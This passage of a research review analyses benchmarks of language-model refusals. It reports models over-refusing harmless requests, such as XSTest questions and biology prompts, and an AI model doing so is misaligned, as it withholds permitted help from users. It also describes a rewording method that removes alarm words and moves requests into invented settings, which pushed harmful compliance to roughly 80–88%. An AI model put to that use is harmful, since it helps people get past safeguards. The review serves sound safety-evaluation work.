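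In 2023, Röttger and colleagues applied similar reasoning to chatbots. Their test, XSTest, has 250 safe questions in ten groups of 25, covering such things as words with two meanings, figures of speech, video games and historical events. One asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The researchers also made 200 unsafe questions by slightly editing the safe ones, for example by replacing the Python process with a person, so that the intent changed but the vocabulary stayed almost the same.

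Röttger and colleagues labelled the responses by hand. The table shows only full refusals. It includes two of the models both with and without a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. These system prompts stressed safety.

| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, with system prompt | 38.0% | 99.5% | 61.5 points |
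| Llama 2 70B, without | 14.0% | 97.5% | 83.5 points |
| Mistral 7B, with system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 77.9 points |
| Mistral 7B, without | 0.8% | 23.5% | 22.7 points |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 91.1 points |

All these models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They do show that a system prompt can change the threshold for refusing without any change to the model itself. The prompt made Mistral refuse far more of the unsafe questions and about twelve times as many of the safe ones.

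Röttger and colleagues concluded that lexical overfitting was the likely cause of the wrongful refusals. They suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety data, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data. XSTest cannot directly measure the effect of alarm words because nearly all its questions contain them. Their conclusion therefore assumes that the models would have answered similar questions without those words. This is plausible, since chatbots seldom refuse to explain how to stop a computer program.

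Some refusals don't fit the diagnosis as well. Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games and films, but in most cases it had recognised the context. One reply read that it could not give advice on killing people "whether in a video game or in real life". That could be a policy about fiction rather than a misreading of a word. Röttger and colleagues accept that such a policy may be worthwhile, since people also use fiction to disguise harmful requests.

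They also warn that XSTest has "negative predictive power": failing it reveals a weakness, but passing it does not establish a general strength.

### Over-refusal in 2026

More recent models refuse far fewer of the safe questions in XSTest. In the 2026 audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, the over-refusal rate was 9.78% for Llama-2-7B, 4.22% for Llama-3-8B and 0.67% for Llama-3.3-70B. Four models refused none of the safe questions. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-7B, also had the highest rate of harmful answers to the unsafe questions, 12.44%, so it probably answered every safe question because it is less likely to refuse in general.

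The audit's XSTest rates are probably too low. Each corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 450, the size of the full test, but over-refusals should be divided by the 250 safe questions and harmful answers by the 200 unsafe ones. If Al Hasan and Biswas divided by 450 instead, the true over-refusal rate for Llama-2-7B is 17.6%, and DeepSeek-R1-7B answered 28% of the unsafe questions harmfully. The ranking of the models would not change.

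The identity words that caused errors in toxicity classifiers still cause refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. For harmless prompts about Jewish people, the rate was 16.32%.

The audit covers only openly downloadable models, most of them small. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe questions. They refused much more often on two harder sets of supposedly harmless prompts. Refusal rates ranged from 6.2% (Claude Opus 5) to 32.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) on OR-Bench-Hard, and from 15.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 45.2% (Haiku 4.5) on FalseReject.

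These figures include only the refusals the models wrote themselves. A guard model blocked a further 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, almost three times as many as Opus 5 itself refused, so a user would have got no answer to 23.6% of the prompts.

It is hard to know how many of the refusals on the harder sets are mistakes. OR-Bench deliberately includes prompts that are more borderline than questions about Python processes, and a cautious developer might want its model to refuse some of them. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers have had plenty of time to train on it or on similar questions. Its low scores are good evidence that current models can handle familiar cases, such as killing a process, but weaker evidence that they no longer rely on wording to decide what to refuse.

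Over-refusal can still be extreme within a single subject. On the biological research prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign requests 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 12 benign prompts, each asked five times. But Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time across all the prompts, including risky ones, which suggests that in biology it was responding mainly to the subject.

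### Changing the wording of harmful requests

Over-refusal concerns only the harmless requests in the two-by-two test. The harmful requests matter more for obscure harms, because they show whether a model still refuses when alarming words are missing.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested all four groups on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model. Kwon fixed the list of alarm words and the labels before seeing any results, then sorted existing prompts into groups of 120. The model refused every harmful prompt, with or without alarm words, as well as 59% of the harmless prompts with alarm words and 8% of those without. On average, harmful intent raised the refusal rate by 66.5 points and alarm words raised it by 25.5 points. The effect of the words came entirely from the harmless prompts.

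However, the model refused every prompt in both harmful groups, so the test could not have shown that alarm words make refusals of harmful requests more likely. Kwon therefore repeated it on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less readily. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarm words and 59% of those without. If each group again had 120 prompts, the margin of error on the difference is about ±12 points, so the true effect could be zero or nearly 20 points.

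Kwon's harmful prompts all came from AdvBench. Even without the listed words, a prompt from that set is usually a blunt command to do something criminal, so the experiment mostly tested how the absence of particular words affects refusals when the intent is still obvious. The harmless groups came from two different collections, and Kwon accepts that the 51-point difference between them is an upper limit on the effect of the words. Kwon also detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which Jordan found unreliable in both directions. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% where judges found 20.9%, and Opus 5 a rate of 7.0% where judges found 11.5%.

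A more controlled test of the effect changes one word and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, did this with eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Replacing an alarm word with a milder synonym lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points, depending on the model. But a synonym can also change the request. Two AI judges not involved in the editing accepted only 58% and 71% of the edited prompts as asking for the same thing. On the prompts that the stricter judge accepted, refusals fell by 1 to 11 points. Changing a neutral word lowered refusals by 1 to 4 points.

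The number of harmful answers also rose by less than the number of refusals fell. Measured harmfulness rose by at most 4 points, presumably because many of the responses were evasive or harmless. Counting only refusals can therefore exaggerate the danger of a change in wording.

Zhang and colleagues also added an unrelated alarm word to the end of harmful prompts that the models had often answered, and refusals rose by between 10 and 49 points. The original request was still there in full, so the models may have been reacting to the word regardless of its meaning. They may instead have been refusing what they took to be a new, stranger request. A test on harmless prompts supports this second explanation for one model. When the researchers added strongly charged words to those prompts, 98.6% of the model's refusals treated the added word as part of the request.

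Golchin and Wetter report a far larger effect. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite harmful requests from three benchmarks to remove alarming words and move each request from the real world to an invented setting. The rewrites were meant to keep each request's purpose and details. They then gave the original and rewritten requests to ten models for each benchmark, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o, Grok 4 and a version of Claude Sonnet.

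| Benchmark | Requests | Mean harmful compliance, original | Mean harmful compliance, rewritten | Range across models, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 80–96% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 71–89% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 74–97% |

The rate rose for every model on every benchmark. The smallest increase was 44 percentage points, for Grok 4 on HarmBench, where it had already answered 36% of the original requests harmfully. Golchin and Wetter had removed near-duplicates, so the repetition in AdvBench cannot account for the result. They had also designed the rewriting method without using StrongREJECT, so it is unlikely to work only on the prompts used to design it.

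They infer from this that models refuse mainly because of alarm words, and that developers' private safety training probably relies on the same words. The claim about training is a guess about data they have not seen, although similar results across so many developers make it more credible. The claim about refusals depends on how the rewriting changed the requests.

### Whether the rewritten requests stayed dangerous

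Golchin and Wetter changed both the words and the setting when they rewrote the requests, but they did not test the two changes separately. Doing so would take four versions of each request: the original, one with only the alarming words replaced, one with only the setting changed to an invented one, and one with both changes. They tested only the first and the last. The 84-point rise on AdvBench is therefore the combined effect of both changes, and an unknown part of it is due to the setting.

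The setting could matter a great deal, because it is often a good reason to answer. XSTest counts a refusal to discuss weapons in a video game as an error. A model that has learned to avoid this error will be more willing to answer questions about games, and some of its answers will count as harmful compliance in Golchin and Wetter's test. The model is at fault only if its answer would help someone do harm outside the game.

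To check for this, Golchin and Wetter had a judge rate each response to a rewritten request on two five-point scales. The first measured how unsafe the response was relative to the purpose of the original request, so a response should have been rated safer if the rewrite had lost that purpose. The second measured how practical the details would be in the real world, allowing for reasonable adjustments. A response counted as harmful only if it fell in the top three levels of both scales. The judge rated responses to the original requests on safety alone, so the practicality condition could only weaken the finding.

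The practicality condition had almost no effect. Dropping it would raise the AdvBench result only from 87.54% to 88.16%. On average, the judge rated between 98% and nearly 100% of the unsafe responses as practical, depending on the benchmark. Perhaps nearly all of them were usable, but a lenient judge would give the same result. The judge was also GPT-5.1, the model that had written the rewrites. If it wrongly classifies a certain kind of rewrite as preserving the danger of the original, it could make that mistake in both roles.

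Three human experts rated 100 randomly chosen responses. The judge agreed with the majority of them 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality, which is more often than the experts agreed with each other (82% and 77%). However, a judge can score well by always giving the more common label. If the experts called 94 of the 100 responses practical, a judge that called every response practical would also score 94%. Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that one label was far more common than the other, and give this as their reason for not reporting a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Such statistics can give odd results when one label dominates, but without one it is hard to tell how much better the judge did than always choosing the more common label.

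Even so, errors by the judge cannot explain most of the increase. If it had wrongly labelled safe responses as harmful in 10% of all responses to the rewritten AdvBench requests, the true rate of harmful responses would still be about 78%, compared with 3.86% for the originals. For the finding to be wrong, the judge and the human experts would have to make the same mistake, such as believing that a vivid plan set in an imaginary world would work in the real one. A stricter test would give the original requests to a model without refusal training, then ask specialists to compare its answers with those to the rewritten requests, without telling them which were which. If the answers to the rewritten requests were much less useful, the rewriting would have made the requests less dangerous as well as changing their wording.

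Zhang and colleagues measured much smaller effects, but they changed only one word, left the rest of a fairly explicit prompt in place, and used smaller models, so their results do not contradict these. Together, the two experiments suggest that changing a single word has a modest effect on refusals of harmful requests, and that changing the presentation completely has a very large one. It is still unknown how much of the large effect would remain if the request stayed in the real world. Some of it probably would, but there is no good basis for estimating that it would be near 84 points.

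### Why rewording says little about unfamiliar harms

All three experiments used harmful requests from established collections, which consist largely of well-known subjects. Rewriting a request about identity theft makes the wording unfamiliar, but the harm is still well known, and safety data almost certainly covers it. If a model answers the rewritten request, its refusals have failed to extend to new wording, but this doesn't show whether they extend to new harms. A model might refuse every disguised request about identity theft and still help someone forge a dam inspection, or do the opposite.

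Adding salience as a third feature can expand the two-by-two test to cover both. Each of the original four groups is split into well-known and obscure harms, matched for severity, making eight groups.

The invented model from the start of this section refuses 98% of requests about well-known harms when they contain alarm words and 60% when they are plainly worded. Suppose it refuses 55% of plainly worded requests about obscure harms. The wording then accounts for 38 points of the 43-point gap between 98% and 55%, and unfamiliarity accounts for the other five. Someone who compared only those two rates could mistake the whole gap for a failure to extend refusals to obscure harms. If the model instead refused 20% of the obscure requests, unfamiliarity would account for 40 points and the wording for the same 38.

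A researcher who cannot fill all eight groups should therefore start with plainly worded harmful requests, covering both well-known and obscure harms. Alarming versions are sometimes hard to write for obscure harms, because many of them have no notorious vocabulary. Comparing only the plain versions avoids this problem and keeps the effect of alarming words from being mistaken for an effect of obscurity.

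## Testing hazards that take specialist knowledge to recognise

A model may fail to refuse a request about a specialist hazard because the hazard is obscure, or because the request is milder, vaguer or more politely phrased than the bomb-making requests it refuses. A fair test therefore needs pairs of requests that differ only in how well known the hazard is, and the level of danger is the hardest thing to match.

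### Matching the danger

Regulations are a convenient source of severity ratings because they are public and were written without chatbots in mind. But each regulation ranks only the hazards in its own field. A fire-safety code and a schedule of controlled drugs have no common scale, so a researcher can reliably match two hazards only if they appear in the same list. Regulations also rate materials rather than requests, so a material has the same rating whether a user asks how to dispose of it or how to spread it.

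*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve both problems by rating each question on a five-level scale that combines the regulatory status of the hazard with the extent, permanence and intent of the harm. However, three language models assigned the levels by majority vote, and human experts saw only the ties and the questions that the models refused to rate. A model that doesn't recognise an obscure hazard may rate it as mild. A researcher would then pair it with a well-known hazard that is actually less dangerous, and the test would understate the problem.

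The alternative is to have specialists rate how bad each hazard is from a description that leaves out its name and gives only its effects, such as how many people it harms and whether the damage is reversible. Some specialists will guess the name anyway, but hiding it should still reduce the tendency to rate familiar dangers as worse.

The specialists should rate each aspect of a hazard separately. Li and colleagues had three doctoral candidates rate models' answers to 173 hazardous questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the raters' agreement was only 0.568 for overall harmfulness, compared with 0.811 for whether someone could carry out the instructions and 0.768 for how much the answer added to public knowledge. They were rating answers rather than hazards, but a single rating of a hazard's severity would probably also produce lower agreement. Careful rating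 is also slow, taking about an hour and a half per sample.

Yu and colleagues recommend stating the uncertainty in risk estimates. A researcher could then check whether any difference in refusal rates between well-known and obscure hazards would remain if the obscure ones were one level milder than experts estimated.

### Measuring obscurity separately

Salience needs to be measured separately, in two ways. The first is how often the hazard appears in general text, such as a large collection of web pages, which roughly indicates how familiar the public is with it. The second is how often the hazard appears in safety data. Outsiders usually have to estimate this frequency from public datasets.

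Counts of how often a hazard appears in general text and in safety data should both cover all its common names, since a substance that is rare under its systematic name may be common under a trade name. A logarithmic scale makes sense for comparing the counts, because the difference between 10 and 100 mentions probably matters more than the difference between 10,010 and 10,100. Keeping the counts separate lets a researcher look for hazards that are common in one source and rare in the other. If models refuse requests about hazards that are common in general text but rare in safety data, their refusals have probably extended beyond the training examples.

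The task, the amount of detail requested, the tone and the length should stay constant within each pair. The simplest way to do this is to write one request and insert each of two hazards of equal severity. A researcher can also insert two names for the same hazard, one plain and one technical. This matches severity exactly, but it tests only whether the model connects an unfamiliar name with a hazard it may already recognise by its plain name. A model could pass that test and still fail on a hazard that is obscure under every name.

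### How SoSBench was built

SoSBench is the most detailed public test of refusals on specialist hazards. Jiang and colleagues wrote 500 prompts for each of six sciences: biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. They built it in four stages:

1. They collected hazardous terms from regulations and official classifications.
2. They looked up alternative names in scientific databases, including technical synonyms, formulas, trade names and street names.
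3. They put the terms into request templates, some of which came from AdvBench and some from people on the team.
4. They had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts from the old ones, and tested these on three small models with relatively weak safety training.

The fourth stage also filtered the prompts. Jiang and colleagues considered a request about a term unsuitable for the benchmark if none of the small models gave a harmful answer to any version of it, because they reasoned that stronger models would either refuse the request or not know enough to answer. The process also favoured prompts that had already drawn harmful answers. A prompt that had drawn them from two of the small models was three times as likely to become the starting point for a new prompt as one that had drawn none.

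The sources differ greatly in how much they indicate about danger. For chemistry, Jiang and colleagues took only substances with the highest ratings for flammability or instability. The medical terms come from an international classification of diseases, which lists illnesses and doesn't rank ways to hurt people, so the severity of a medical prompt depends almost entirely on the request it contains.

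### What the models did

Jiang and colleagues tested 26 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and had GPT-5 judge the responses. The table shows the harmful compliance rate for some of them. The last column is the average for the five sciences other than pharmacology.

| Model | All six sciences | Pharmacology | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 96.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 85.0% | 43.3% |
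| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.7% | 78.4% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 14.1% | 37.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 41.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17.7% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking | 14.5% | 21.0% | 13.2% |

Pharmacology was the worst subject for 24 of the 26 models. Jiang and colleagues attribute such weak results to thin coverage in earlier benchmarks. But recreational drugs are a well-known danger, and at least one earlier test concentrated on them. In *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025), 86% of the 512 prompts concerned controlled substances.

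A difference in severity is at least as plausible an explanation. Some of the pharmacology terms come from a US schedule of drugs with accepted medical uses and moderate to low potential for abuse. A model that is more willing to discuss these drugs than to discuss the most unstable chemicals may be behaving properly. Without severity ratings for each prompt, there is no way to tell how much of the pharmacology gap is a failure.

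"Thinking" in the table means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave harmful responses a third as often with thinking as without. This suggests that in many cases it could recognise the danger but failed to when it answered immediately. Its developer may also have trained the two modes differently, so thinking may not explain the whole difference.

The benefit was much smaller for Opus 4.1, and in chemistry its rate rose from 12.8% to 16.6%. More reasoning didn't necessarily help either. When Jiang and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a larger reasoning budget, its rate rose from 12.5% to 16.7%. They count any visible reasoning as part of the response, so a model that works through a dangerous procedure and then declines may still fail.

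### Why the comparison with AdvBench is unfair

Jiang and colleagues contrast these results with AdvBench, where GPT-4.1's harmful compliance rate can be as low as 0%. AdvBench consists largely of blunt requests about famous harms, and the two benchmarks differ in several other ways, so the 50-point gap does not isolate the effect of specialist knowledge.

SoSBench and AdvBench prompts differ in wording as well as subject. For SoSBench, GPT-4o-mini was told to avoid alarm words and write prompts that look innocent to a general reader but that an expert would recognise as harmful. A typical SoSBench prompt is therefore both less familiar and less alarming than a typical AdvBench prompt. Since wording alone can change refusal rates, some of the gap in refusals between the two benchmarks would probably remain if GPT-4o-mini followed the same instructions to write about a well-known hazard such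 as bombs.

Some of the prompts may also be innocent. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the benchmark with a question about a common industrial gas that an engineer could reasonably ask. Zhu (2026) argues in *SafeSci* that the safety of a scientific question depends on its context and that such questions should not be classified as universally safe or unsafe. A useful answer to an ambiguous question is not clear evidence that the model should have refused.

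The filter also widens the gap. It selects for requests that at least some models answer harmfully, so SoSBench cannot show how often models answer obscure hazardous requests in general. AdvBench had no such filter. GPT-4.1 would probably do worse on AdvBench too if it were cut down to the prompts that three weak models answer.

The severity may also differ. Li and colleagues compared benchmarks on their five-level scale and found that SoSBench leaned towards the lower levels. Jiang and colleagues classified 37.1% of its prompts as requests for harmful writing and only 24.1% as requests for instructions or procedures. A false article about a cure can hurt people, but recognising the harm in promoting fake medicine doesn't require knowledge of an obscure hazard.

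A fair comparison would use the same generator, instructions and filter to produce a second set of prompts about well-known hazards, and the same judge to score both sets. Jiang and colleagues used different judges: the guard model LlamaGuard for the AdvBench result and GPT-5 for SoSBench.

### How much the judge matters

Jiang and colleagues checked several possible judges against labels that they had assigned by hand. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 85.2% of the time and LlamaGuard 84.9%, which makes them look interchangeable. But they make opposite mistakes. The published accuracy, F1 score (which combines missed harmful answers and false alarms) and correlation for each judge are enough to work out the counts, which fit a sample of 1,130 responses:

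| Judge | Responses labelled harmful | Harmful responses missed | Safe responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 68.8% | 15 of 641 (2%) | 152 of 489 (31%) |
| LlamaGuard | 49.6% | 126 of 641 (20%) | 45 of 489 (9%) |

GPT-5 flags 19 percentage points more of the same responses as unsafe than LlamaGuard does. The change of judge could therefore account for a substantial part of GPT-4.1's 50-point gap, though probably well under half. The 19 points can't simply be subtracted from each model's score, because the sample deliberately mixed responses that LlamaGuard had called safe and unsafe. Several models also have total rates below 31%, so GPT-5 can't be wrongly flagging 31% of the safe responses from every model. It presumably labels flat refusals correctly but mislabels some partial or cautious answers.

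Inspect Evals' *SOS BENCH*, a version of the test for a UK government evaluation toolkit, uses GPT-4.1 as its default judge and quotes an earlier version of the paper that recommended it. The judge has since changed, so rates from the two versions are not strictly comparable. The current paper also gives two figures for DeepSeek-R1, 84.9% in its results and 79.1% in its conclusion. The lower figure looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

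Agreement with human labels is also a limited check, because the benchmark's creators labelled the sample themselves and it takes considerable expertise to tell whether an answer about advanced chemistry would work. Li and colleagues altered critical values in responses to 200 harmful questions so that the procedures would fail, and the scores from judges that rate overall harmfulness barely changed. Scores from a judge using the StrongREJECT method also fell by 54% when Li and colleagues added safety warnings but left the harmful content intact.

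Their own method did better. It has a model write a checklist of what a working answer would need, then search for evidence on each technical claim. Its score fell by 27% when the values were wrong and changed little when only warnings were added. They also report agreement of 0.774 with the experts, against 0.147 to 0.407 for four other methods using the same underlying model. This comparison is somewhat generous. The expert score that the methods had to match uses Li and colleagues' own formula:

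score = severity × (usability + new information) / 8

Severity runs from 1 to 5, the other two ratings run from 1 to 4, and a refusal scores zero. The paper's method and the experts start from the same severity level for each question, so they automatically agree on part of the score.

Whether a judge's ignorance matters depends on what the researcher wants to measure. SoSBench instructs its judge to count any direct compliance as harmful, even if the answer is only partly correct. This helps explain why the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a harmful-response rate of 94.8%, although a model that small is unlikely to know much advanced science. The rate measures willingness to comply, which is the right measure for testing whether refusals extend to obscure harms. It does not show how often the model gave a criminal useful help.

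### A more direct test within SoSBench

SoSBench already contains a better comparison than the one with AdvBench. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade how hard each prompt is to understand:

| Level | What the reader needs | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The prompt names the hazard in plain language | 28.0% |
| Medium | Knowledge of technical terms, formulas or codes | 62.2% |
| Hard | Professional knowledge, perhaps with a database or the research literature | 9.8% |

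More than a quarter of the benchmark's prompts therefore involve hazards that take no specialist knowledge to recognise. If models gave harmful answers to the hard prompts more often than to the easy ones, that would be much stronger evidence that obscurity matters, because both sets had the same generator, filter and judge.

Neither the paper nor Jiang and colleagues' project page reports results by level. The samples, about 840 easy prompts and 294 hard ones, are large enough for a useful comparison. For a model that answers around half of them harmfully, the 95% margin of error on the difference between levels would be about ±7 percentage points. Levels should be compared within each science, since otherwise a difference might only reflect one subject having more hard prompts and milder hazards.

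The test would still be imperfect. The levels measure how much a reader has to know, which is only one part of salience, and a single model assigned them. The hard prompts may also contain fewer alarm words. But similar results at all three levels would count against the view that unfamiliar terms are the main reason models answer these prompts.

### Telling ignorance from refusal

Jiang and colleagues ran a pilot on five models to separate deliberate refusals from responses that were harmless only because the model lacked the knowledge to help. For each harmless response, they asked the model whether it had the knowledge to answer innocent questions involving the same scientific terms. They counted the response as a deliberate refusal if the model answered yes and attributed it to ignorance if the model answered no.

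Ignorance accounted for 2.5% of all responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lowest share, and 9.4% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, the highest. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the harmless responses came from safety training. That seems right, but ignorance can account for a larger share of the harmless responses than these figures suggest. Grok-3 gave harmless responses to only 16% of the prompts, and ignorance accounted for 2.6% of all its responses, so it may explain about one in six of the harmless ones.

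The pilot relies on the models' own reports, which may overstate what they know. A test with known answers is more reliable. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These two models also had the lowest rates of harmful answers in part of HarmBench, so their low rates are probably not due to a lack of knowledge.

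Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows how a model can seem safer because it knows less. They tested the model Mixtral before and after a procedure designed to remove dangerous knowledge of subjects including biology and chemistry, not to teach refusals. Its harmful compliance rate fell from 79.2% to 57.2% in biology but hardly changed in chemistry. Someone who saw only the biology results might conclude that the model had become better at refusing.

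The pilot also leaves out harmful responses, which matter most for obscure hazards. A researcher could test whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it by asking it, in a fresh conversation, what the term means, what the main danger is, and whether the original request is safe. If it answers all three correctly, missing knowledge probably doesn't explain its failure to refuse.

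A model can know the science and still miss the danger. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, none of the models tested on identifying laboratory hazards scored above 70%. Those questions were openly about safety, so a model that has to notice the danger unprompted might do worse. Extra scientific training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Six science-specialist models that Jiang and colleagues tested had harmful compliance rates between 59.3% and 91.5%, perhaps because the extra training had weakened their refusals or because they had received little safety training.

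### Results from 2026

Tests of newer models have not settled the matter. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined SoSBench prompts with its own and again found that pharmacy had the highest rate of harmful answers when users asked directly. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 63.4% of pharmacy prompts harmfully, compared with an average of 23.9% across seven subjects. Because the two benchmarks share prompts, this is weak evidence of a general problem with pharmacology. The overall rates also depend heavily on the test set-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 23.3% on ForesightSafety Bench and 42.8% on SoSBench.

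Li and colleagues wrote 3,000 new questions for SciHazard, 2,400 hazardous and 600 harmless, across 12 disciplines. The harmless questions use the same alarming terms as the hazardous ones but ask about defence, detection or emergency response. The last column below gives the average harmfulness of the responses that were not refusals, scored with the formula above (maximum 5).

| Model | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions refused | Harmfulness when not refusing |
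|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 26.0% | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% | 74.8% | 1.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6% | 56.7% | 1.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 22.8% | 2.33 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 81.4% | 18.3% | 3.42 |

GPT-5.4 had a low refusal rate, but its answers were the least harmful of any standard model in the test. This is consistent with training models to give safe partial answers, as Yuan and colleagues described for OpenAI. Grok-4.1-Fast refused most of the hazardous questions but gave the most harmful answers to the rest. Counting only refusals when comparing well-known and obscure hazards could therefore lead to safe partial answers being classed as failures.

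GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 refused harmless questions more often than hazardous ones. Lexical overfitting alone can't easily explain this, because both kinds of question contain the same terms. The danger may be more explicit in the harmless questions, since someone asking about an emergency has no reason to be indirect. Whatever the reason, Sonnet 4.6's 54.5% is poor evidence that it recognised the hazards.

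SciHazard doesn't separate well-known hazards from obscure ones, and its developers' newer models may behave differently. But every question has a severity level, so a researcher could count how often each hazard appears in general text and safety data, then compare refusals for common and rare hazards within each level.

### A worked example with matched pairs

Suppose a researcher has written 200 pairs of requests. Each pair asks for the same thing in the same tone, once about a well-known hazard and once about an obscure one of equal severity, and neither version contains alarm words. A model gives these invented results:

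| | Obscure version refused | Obscure version not refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-known version refused** | 140 | 30 |
| **Well-known version not refused** | 6 | 24 |

The model refuses 170 of the well-known versions (85%) and 146 of the obscure ones (73%), a gap of 12 percentage points. It treats both versions alike in 164 of the 200 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the other 36. In 30 of those it refuses only the well-known version, and in 6 it refuses only the obscure one.

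If obscurity made no difference, those 36 pairs should split roughly 18 to 18. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

(30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 576 / 36 = 16

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 16 less than once in 10,000. The 95% margin of error on the gap is about ±5.6 points, so the true difference is probably between 6 and 18 points. Treating the two sets of requests as unrelated would widen the margin to about ±7.9 points, because it would ignore that some tasks are more likely to be refused whichever hazard they mention.

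The calculation assumes the pairs are independent. If the researcher made all 200 by inserting different hazards into ten templates, the true margin would be wider, just as near-duplicates make a benchmark's score look too precise. A high McNemar statistic also doesn't mean the pairs were well matched. If the specialists had slightly overrated the danger of the obscure hazards, the 12-point gap could be a reasonable response to milder requests.

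The researcher should therefore examine the 30 pairs in which the model refused only the well-known version. If the model can't explain the obscure hazard in most of them, it needs to learn more about those hazards before its refusals can cover them. If it explains the hazard correctly and calls the request unsafe when asked, the knowledge is already there and the problem is how the model decides whether to refuse.

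## Comparing refusals across categories of harm

Writing matched pairs takes a lot of expert work. It is easier and more common to sort an existing set of harmful requests into categories, such as violent crime or medical advice, and compare how often a model refuses requests in each. This quickly shows where refusals are rare, but it doesn't explain why.

### How to read a result by category

A model can have a high average rate of safe responses and still do poorly in one category of harm. In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) tested small open models on 4,488 harmful prompts in 16 categories. One, beaver-7b-v3.0, gave safe responses to at least 94.5% of the prompts in each of 15 categories but to only 62.3% of those about adult content. The average of its 16 rates was 95.5%.

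A category's rate is less reliable when it is based on fewer prompts. Tran and colleagues used about 200 prompts on adult content, so the 62.3% has a margin of error of roughly ±7 percentage points, which is too small for chance to explain the weakness. Many benchmarks have only ten prompts per category, and a model that refuses all ten could still have a true refusal rate as low as 69%.

Picking out the worst category after seeing the results is also risky. Suppose a model has a true refusal rate of 90% in each of ten categories, and each category has 50 prompts. The highest and lowest measured rates will typically differ by about 13 points. A researcher who finds a weak category this way should test it again with new prompts.

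The choice of judge can matter even more. Tran and colleagues also used the guard model Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses, which put beaver-7b-v3.0's rate for adult content at 92.6%. Adult content was still the worst category, but it was about 5 points below the next-worst instead of 32. One of the prompts only asks the model how it feels about a consensual sexual practice, so the judges may have disagreed mainly about what counts as harmful.

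"Refusal" can mean different things. The overall refusal rate in *RefusalBench* was 31.5% or 47.3%, depending on whether partial answers counted as refusals. A category's rate may also include blocks by a guard model, especially in subjects such as biology.

### AIR-Bench 2024

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bases its categories on eight government regulations from the EU, the US and China and 16 policies from nine AI companies. Most early benchmarks took theirs from previous research or common sense. *AIR-BENCH 2024* sorts the risks mentioned in these regulations and policies into four levels of increasing detail, with four broad groups at the top, then 16, 45 and 314 categories.

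Three existing benchmarks each covered only some of the 45 categories. HarmBench covered 12, and SALAD-Bench, the broadest, which combines eight earlier datasets, covered 32. None of the three benchmarks covered automated decisions about people, which regulations in all three jurisdictions mention.

AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts, about 18 for each specific category, but not all of them are independent. Zeng and colleagues used language models to draft five to ten basic prompts per category, then added versions that use unusual dialects or appeal to authority. The refusal rates for the 45 broader categories are more reliable because each has about 127 prompts.

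Average refusal rates for the 22 models in the test ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Models refused requests for hate speech most consistently. They refused much less often when asked for political persuasion, automated decisions, or advice in regulated industries such as medicine, law and finance. Even the Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of the requests for advice.

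Nearly everyone has heard of propaganda and bad medical advice, but such subjects were rare or missing in some safety benchmarks. People also have good reasons to ask about them. One AIR-Bench prompt gives an assistant at a bank a customer's income, debts and credit score and asks whether he should get a loan. EU law treats this as a high-risk use of AI, which it allows under certain conditions. AIR-Bench gives no credit for adding a warning to an answer, so it counts careful and reckless answers alike as failures.

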